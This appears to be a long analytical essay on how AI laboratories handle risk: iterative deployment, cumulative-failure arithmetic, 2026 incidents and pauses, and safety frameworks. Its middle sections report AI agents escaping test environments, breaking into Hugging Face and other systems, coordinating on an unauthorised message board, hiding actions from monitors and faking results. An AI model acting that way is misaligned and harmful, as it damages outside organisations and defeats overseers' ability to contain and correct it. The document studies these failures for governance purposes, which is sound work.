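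Using a model internally before release is a cautious step when the faults are ordinary, because employees will find a confusing menu or a wrong answer before any customer sees it. But if a model tampered with the training of its successors, the danger that Anthropic describes, staff would have to search everything it had touched, which could be nearly everything at a laboratory where models write most of the code.

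The sycophantic update shows how well public release can work when the laboratory keeps control of the model. OpenAI took only three days to notice the fault and begin removing it. But reversing the update could not undo its consequences. Someone who quit a job that weekend on the model's flattering advice would not automatically have got it back. Terms of service also don't protect bystanders, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster with an AI-generated voice and may never have used the product herself.

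After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't complete the cycle of trial and error by repairing every copy. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. Users can also remove safeguards. Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly released models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. But releasing weights also lets independent researchers study a model without the company's permission, and the company can't cut off their access.

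A model's low potential for harm may be enough on its own to make releasing its weights acceptable. We therefore learn more from the stage and the model's capability together than from the stage alone. Publishing the weights of a weak translation model could be much safer than privately testing an agent that is good at hacking. A developer could also run a model on its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. The release would still be permanent, but the developer would know far more about the model by then.

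### When society is the laboratory

In *Society as a Laboratory* (1994), the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued that modern scientific research, along with its risks, increasingly takes place in the wider society. Researchers have traditionally had great freedom to make mistakes because the consequences stayed within the laboratory, but with some technologies they can't be kept there. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear reactor, for example, but they can't learn everything about how a plant and its operators behave together until the plant runs. Putting such a technology into use is therefore partly an experiment on the people nearby, even if nobody calls it one.

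OpenAI's best argument for early release fits this description. If real use reveals faults that no testing beforehand could find, then a release is partly an experiment, and the public takes part in it. A laboratory that defends a release as a way of learning about danger therefore can't also treat it as an ordinary sale of a finished product, though being an experiment doesn't make the release wrong.

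Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, set out how to judge such experiments in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people can't readily judge its benefits and risks from their limited experience of operating it. He proposes 16 conditions, which he groups under principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them fairly.

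Several of the conditions for avoiding harm describe what a careful laboratory already tries to do. The experimenters should monitor the results, contain the risks as far as reasonable, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should also have no other reasonable way of gaining the knowledge. A staged release meets the conditions on monitoring and scale fairly well. It meets the last condition less well if more months of testing or more research on existing models would have revealed the same faults.

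Van de Poel also wants experimenters to avoid lock-in, which happens when people depend on a technology so heavily that they can't easily abandon it. Once thousands of companies have built products on a model, withdrawing it causes harm of its own, so a model becomes harder to withdraw as it succeeds in the market.

Laboratories do worst on van de Poel's conditions for autonomy, which require that the people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. A customer can close her account but can't withdraw from a labour market or an information system that AI is changing, and nobody could withdraw from a global catastrophe. Van de Poel also requires that harm be reversible or, if it isn't, that the victims receive compensation, and neither would be possible after human extinction.

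Smartphones and social media would probably have failed many of these tests too. Van de Poel offers them as considerations to weigh, so failing some doesn't automatically rule a technology out. A laboratory could raise this as an objection, but like the comparison with railways, it is a weak argument for a system that might leave nobody able to correct its effects.

### Robinson's objection

David Robinson made a similar case in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

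Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting larger as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He concluded that the work now required "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He cited nuclear power and aviation as models, because their layers of protection are supposed to stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

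He blamed the company's way of working more than the people. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought perhaps he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but that the pace made this nearly impossible.

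NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* summarises his complaint too narrowly, as one about discovering problems after deployment. He also cited the failure to contain OpenAI's agents during testing, a criticism that could apply even to a company that had released nothing.

Robinson is right that trial and error guarantees failures, because people using it learn from failures. That alone isn't a reason to reject it, since the aviation and nuclear power industries also learned from their accidents. AI companies can adopt those industries' habits of planning and redundancy, but they can't learn from them how an advanced AI system fails, because nobody knows that yet.

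His standard is also difficult to meet. The Straits Times reports that he thinks the industry has failed to define alignment, let alone master it. If so, no amount of careful planning could bring a company close to perfection on its first attempt at a system that must be aligned to be safe. His argument therefore supports waiting until researchers understand the problem better, and working more carefully in the meantime.

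His most important claim is that the failures are growing. A thousand small failures could leave the world safer if each led to a repair, but a single irreparable failure would outweigh them all.

### Repeating a small chance of disaster

Suppose that every release carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure, and that each release is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one release safely is 0.99, so the chance of getting through 50 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.605. The chance of at least one unrecoverable failure is therefore

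1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

The 1% is an assumption, not an estimate for any real model. The next table shows how the total changes with other values.

| Chance of unrecoverable failure per release | After 10 releases | After 50 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

To keep the total risk over 50 releases below 1%, a laboratory would have to keep the risk of each below about one in 5,000. It would also have to count its competitors' releases, since an unrecoverable failure anywhere could affect everybody. Robinson oversaw reports on 12 launches in at most three and a half years. If five companies launched models at that rate, they would reach 50 launches in about three years.

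This can happen without any manager being reckless. A manager who approves a release with a 99% chance of being safe may feel that she has been careful, and the release will usually turn out to be safe. The danger comes from approving 50 such releases, and perhaps no single manager approves them all.

Real releases are neither independent nor equally risky, and the total is sensitive to both assumptions.

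| Assumption about the risk | Chance of at least one unrecoverable failure in 50 releases |
|---|---|
| An independent 1% every time | 39.5% |
| An even chance that the risk is always 2% or always zero | 31.8% |
| 1% at first, halving after every ten releases | 17.7% |
| A 1% chance that one shared flaw ruins every release, and otherwise no risk | 1.0% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling after every ten releases | 26.8% |

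The 39.5% figure is too high if the releases share the same uncertainty. Successive models often use similar methods, so if those methods are sound for one release, they are probably sound for the next. Many releases are also small updates that add almost no new danger, so counting each as a new 1% risk would exaggerate the total.

It is also too high if laboratories learn quickly enough. If the risk halves after every ten releases, the total never exceeds about 18.2%, however many releases follow. This is the best mathematical defence of iterative deployment, because a company can then take a risk repeatedly without making disaster almost certain. But the lessons have to come from failures small enough to survive, and they have to apply to the next model. About half of the total risk also comes from the first ten releases, before the company has learned much.

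The figure is too low if capability grows faster than the safeguards. In the last row of the table, the process begins ten times safer than in the basic example, but the total reaches 14% after 40 releases and nearly doubles over the next ten. The basic calculation also leaves out models that a company trains and uses internally but never releases, and the possibility that one company's release pushes others to hurry.

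We could not tell from a clean record which of these assumptions is right. If each release carried an independent 1% risk of unrecoverable failure, there would still be a 60.5% chance of 50 releases without one, so a company could easily mistake luck for skill. The problem is worse for extinction, because anyone alive to examine the record would always find it clean. Smaller accidents and near misses are more informative, provided laboratories notice them and report them honestly.

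OpenAI in effect replied to Robinson that its safeguards are keeping up. A spokesperson said it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, The Indian Express reports. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*.

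Some evidence supports the reply. That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model after it failed the company's own safety tests, so managers acted on at least one warning in time. But holding back a finished model can't prevent harm during its training or testing, which is when OpenAI's agents had escaped. To check the company's claim, we would need to know how much capability it believes it can manage, and the spokesperson's statement included no limit.

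## How the laboratories acted after their agents reached outside systems in 2026

OpenAI says it slows down when its safeguards fall behind, and the events of 2026 partly test that claim. That summer and autumn, four leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached real computer systems outside the limits of a test or task. A company loses time and revenue when it stops work, so what it stopped, for how long, and what it kept releasing are better evidence of its risk appetite than its public statements. This evidence is still indirect, because a company may run a dangerous test without noticing the danger, which is more a failure of competence than a choice to take a risk.

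### The incidents and how long disclosure took

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a several-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the report.

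Other companies then reported their own incidents. The table combines the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* with another OpenAI case from Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The April date for Anthropic comes from the Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report.

| Company | What its agents reached | When | Company's disclosure |
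|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, which it did not name | From April | 30 July |
| Meta | One company | By early August | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | US government websites | Summer | 25 September |

OpenAI disclosed the July attack eight days after the period that Greenblatt describes, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. Google took about four months to disclose the attacks, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

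A long delay can mean that a company hid an incident or that it didn't know about one. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, so its delay was at least partly due to slow detection. Slow detection is a different problem from concealment, because a laboratory that takes three months to notice that its model has broken into somebody's network can't limit the damage while it is happening, even if it is honest afterwards.

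The known cases caused little harm. OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on the government websites but obtained only public information, some of which they posted elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also reported a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

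OpenAI also had time to prevent the July attack. The behaviour behind it emerged in the company's research systems in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Only staff who see a warning and carry on have accepted any risk, even if they badly underestimate it.

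### What the companies stopped and what they released

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to models intended for release. It covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward the outputs they prefer. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

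In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. KTVU reports that three days after that pause became public, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

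Meanwhile, both companies continued to release models. In the next table, the late August and early September dates come from *Path to Astra* and an AFP report, and the dates of Anthropic's releases come from Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Date in 2026 | Held back | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week training pause | |
| 28 August | | OpenAI starts its largest planned reinforcement-learning run |
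| 31 August | Anthropic reports halted tests and paused training environments | |
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training after another escape | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | | OpenAI resumes training |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
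| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model | |
| 2 December | | OpenAI announces wider access to its Astra models |

Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to stop supplying its models to Grok Build, a coding tool, because it doubted that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. OpenAI reversed the decision after agreeing on stronger protections for the use of its models.

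OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for about 25 of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October. That is a substantial share for a company in a close race. But neither pause covered all of OpenAI's work, and the first did not prevent another escape. The September incident came only 23 days after the large run started.

### Why OpenAI started again

When OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it resumed within days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September, but Condon dates the decision to halt to 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed the government incidents. The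 company may have stopped one training run first and the rest later, in which case the wider pause lasted less than a week.

OpenAI used the time to block internet access from its research systems and improve its monitoring. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out, which they did in several ways. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression program widely used outside the company.

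Attacking one's own defences gives much better evidence of whether they work than inspecting them on paper. Yet according to The Tribune, OpenAI said only that its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. A harder way might remain, and a more capable model might find it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so good containment matters more for them than for finished models.

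Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, The Straits Times reports. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore resumed on its own judgement that it had met a condition it had set itself and never defined precisely.

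### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought every frontier company should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

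Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the public statement by laboratory employees. Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Companies could keep training models under the plan, but they would have to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

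Amodei did not favour slowing down in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This view weakens the argument that safety researchers always need the next, more capable system. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

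Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

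Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry had no need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's pauses partly support his view, but they don't show that one company can stop for long on its own. A leading company may lose little by pausing for a few weeks, but Amodei thinks the work needs a year or two, and even one year could be long enough for the company to lose its lead.

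President Trump also refused to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted it to were trying to stop a country that led China "by a lot". China's Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The industry could still adopt the first part of the plan without governments, but Amodei acknowledges that an agreement between rivals to limit progress might raise legal problems.

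### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

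Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

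Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on how fast the company is moving. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that rate, a company that lost six weeks out of 26 would still make as much progress in the remaining 20 as it had made in 40 weeks the year before. Even with the delay, it would be moving faster than it had a year earlier. It would take nearly nine such delays to gain one of the extra years that Amodei hopes for.

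Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches concedes that this is a reason to believe in the delay, because a company that lies in a prospectus risks legal penalties.

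The same commentary notes that Anthropic kept releasing commercial products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, but it continued to update Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published. Investors may have liked the caution or considered the delay trivial. Some had to buy regardless because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost.

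In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In an online commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Unless Anthropic can say what evidence would make it stop, its promise does not limit the risk it takes.

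He wants the law to supply some of the missing limits. Among other measures, he proposes that regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. He would also make companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. The two executives did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

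### Restraint or repair after failure

The pauses could show that the laboratories' restraint works or that they add safeguards only after something has gone wrong, and many of the facts fit both explanations. If restraint works, laboratories would sometimes stop because of a warning, before anyone outside is harmed, and give up something valuable to do so. If they only repair failures, they would stop after an incident, fix that weakness and continue until the next one.

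| What happened | Expected if restraint works | Expected if companies only repair failures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not stop after the early warning signs | No | Yes |
| OpenAI paused after its agents had escaped | Yes | Yes |
| Another model got out 23 days after the large run began | No | Yes |
| OpenAI resumed after repairing the flaws it had found | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release | Yes | No, unless recent embarrassment explains it |
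| Anthropic delayed a model without a new incident | Yes | No, unless the earlier incidents explain it |
| Both companies released other models | Yes, if they had good reason to think them safe | Yes |

OpenAI's record on training and testing mostly fits a pattern of fixing problems after failures. The company had weeks of warnings before July but stopped only afterwards, and it had to stop again in September. David Robinson criticised this pattern when he left. OpenAI reacted faster the second time and searched for weaknesses beyond the one that had just caused trouble, but it still seemed to depend on failures to prompt improvements.

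OpenAI's decisions about release look better. Managers cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's researchers objected, before any customer could use the model. The timing leaves some doubt about their motives, because releasing a model prone to unauthorised behaviour days after admitting to another escape would have looked terrible. Even so, a company that cared only about speed could have called the behaviour a minor fault and patched it later.

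Anthropic's delay is harder to classify because it may be both a response to failures and a precaution against worse ones. No incident at Anthropic directly caused it, but Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and Amodei had said that every company should treat the Hugging Face attack as its own.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company sacrificed a competitive advantage for caution before any of the summer's disclosures. The estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and he made it while preparing to sell shares to the public.

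The companies have been willing to give up weeks of training, and sometimes a launch, when the danger was obvious, but we don't know what they would do if the danger were uncertain and stopping meant losing the lead. This evidence doesn't quantify anyone's risk tolerance, and we can't infer what individual researchers would have chosen from what their companies did, because some of them evidently wanted GPT-6.1 Astra held back before their managers agreed.

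### Which working habits failed and which held

Checking before a test that the agent can't get out is a basic precaution, and it failed at all four companies. Some of the causes were mundane. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside security company, and OpenAI's September escape also began with a configuration error. Meta still needed to check the setup itself after hiring a specialist. Preventing mistakes like these doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, though the July attack also involved a previously unknown vulnerability.

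Staff at OpenAI could stop work once managers accepted that there was a problem. The weakness was that work continued after earlier signs of trouble. A rule that automatically halted a test after an unexplained escape would have helped more than another level of approval, because nobody would have had to persuade a busy manager that the sign was serious.

OpenAI's record on outside investigation is mixed. By 29 July it had invited METR and Redwood to investigate, according to an update to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), and the investigators published their findings on the same day as the company's own report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But only three people took part, and they spent six days on site. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI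 asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators' report gives a somewhat longer period, starting on 26 June, but this still leaves out May, when the behaviour first emerged.

An investigation with those limits could explain how the agents behaved during the attack much better than it could explain why OpenAI had let the behaviour develop for two months. METR has since asked that outside experts be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, has. The commenter suggested that the law compel companies that refused.

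Permanent evaluators could find problems before an accident, and Anthropic has begun working with some. However, thezvi writes that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Amodei's model for the arrangement is banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors act for a regulator, though, while an AI company decides what its evaluators see.

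## Written rules and limits on acceptable risk

AI companies write most of the rules their researchers work under. An engineer at a frontier laboratory has to follow her contract and her employer's policies. Apart from whistleblower protections, laws on dangerous AI mostly place duties on the company. If she joins a professional society, she also accepts a code of ethics that other members of her occupation wrote.

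### Codes without licences

The two best-known codes come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE members promise to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. The ACM's 2018 code is more specific about AI. Members must take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either reassess it often while people use it or not deploy it.

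Frontier models clearly fall under that rule, since OpenAI argues that testing can't reveal every way people will use or abuse a model. But a laboratory that practises iterative deployment can say it already reassesses its models often. The rule is also about deployment, so it gives little guidance to an engineer whose agent might escape during a test. The ACM's general duty to avoid harm covers her case, but it is too broad for her to work out from it when to stop.

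Both societies can expel a member who breaks the code, but an expelled engineer could keep working because she needs neither membership nor a licence. American states license the engineers who approve designs for bridges. The council that writes the licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable.

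In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical problems, and told some of them to consider the code when answering. The instruction had no observable effect compared with a control group.

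An experiment of that size could miss a small effect. Its participants also had nothing to lose by ignoring the code, so it shows little about how people would respond to a code if breaking it could end their careers. A code might also help by giving an engineer who already wants to refuse a task something to cite to her manager, a benefit the experiment could not measure.

### The comparison with medicine

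Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that ethics codes can achieve less in AI than in medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent duty to users or bystanders, whose interests may conflict with those of the developers' employers. Medicine also has a long history of working out what good conduct means in particular cases, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that hold doctors to account. Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked all of these.

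One reply is that medicine took a long time to build these institutions, so their absence from a young field doesn't show that it can't have them. Mittelstadt would probably agree, since he suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. Elizabeth Seger offered another reply in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), accepting that broad principles are hard to turn into design rules but arguing that their main value lies in shaping the culture in which developers work. The staff statement on pacing AI development gives her some support, because more than a thousand people at competing companies endorsed a shared aim.

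Licensing individuals might also achieve less in AI than it does in medicine. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, and an inquiry can often identify who made it. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and managers decide whether to release it. Taking away one engineer's licence would do little if the company's processes had caused the failure. Mittelstadt himself recommended paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, the level at which frontier safety frameworks apply.

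### How a frontier safety framework works

METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies follow roughly the same procedure.

The company first identifies a danger and how a model could bring it about, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff then test the model for the abilities this would require, perhaps by comparing what novices can do with and without its help. They check the results against a threshold the company set beforehand. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is meaningful help that would enable someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. Its "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

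When a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI went through this procedure in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was about to finish. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed that rating on 1 September. Even Critical, the highest threshold, doesn't forbid a release, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, though the public version refused advanced hacking requests.

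Each step leaves room for judgement. "Meaningful" help has no exact definition, and a model may perform worse in a test than it would for a determined criminal. Companies can also fail to identify a danger, and so set no test or threshold for it. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve policies had no process for finding unknown kinds of risk.

### The rules at three companies

The table compares the policies of the three leading laboratories. The entries for Google DeepMind describe the version in force in December 2025.

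| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), under revision since August 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Include new chemical and biological weapons and faster AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, faster AI research, misalignment |
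| Main requirement | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | Published risk reports and dated safety goals | Security and safeguards suited to the model's abilities |
| Stopping development | Promises to halt at the Critical level until safeguards are ready | Free to pause, but no longer promises to do so alone | Sets conditions, in weaker terms than OpenAI's |
| Oversight | Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | Outside reviewers whom its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

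OpenAI has changed its procedures since the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company has also extended its monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

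The framework itself is less demanding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. The new reviews require stronger evidence, but OpenAI still judges whether that evidence is sufficient.

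Google DeepMind's policy became vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set one threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues report that the company replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". It also removed the names of three councils that oversaw decisions, and added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a release adds to what competitors have already created. Such a provision allows a company to lower its standards when its rivals do.

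### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, the company replaced this policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

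Stelling and colleagues quote an exception that weakened Anthropic's old promise. If a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because it reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Stelling and colleagues also credit the company with explaining the 2026 change at length, whereas Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their policies without a clear justification.

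The case for the change is much the same as the case for joining the race, which is that less careful laboratories would otherwise lead. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would set a company back, and a company that waits until then to decide whether the setback is acceptable has not really committed itself.

thezvi's online commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a list of complaints that the critic Nathan Calvin put to Dario Amodei, including the loss of this promise. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept such losses, but the company remained free to choose differently each time.

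Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It used that freedom in November by delaying its next model. The delay shows that a company can be more cautious than its rules require, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its managers wanted to continue and only a rule required them to stop.

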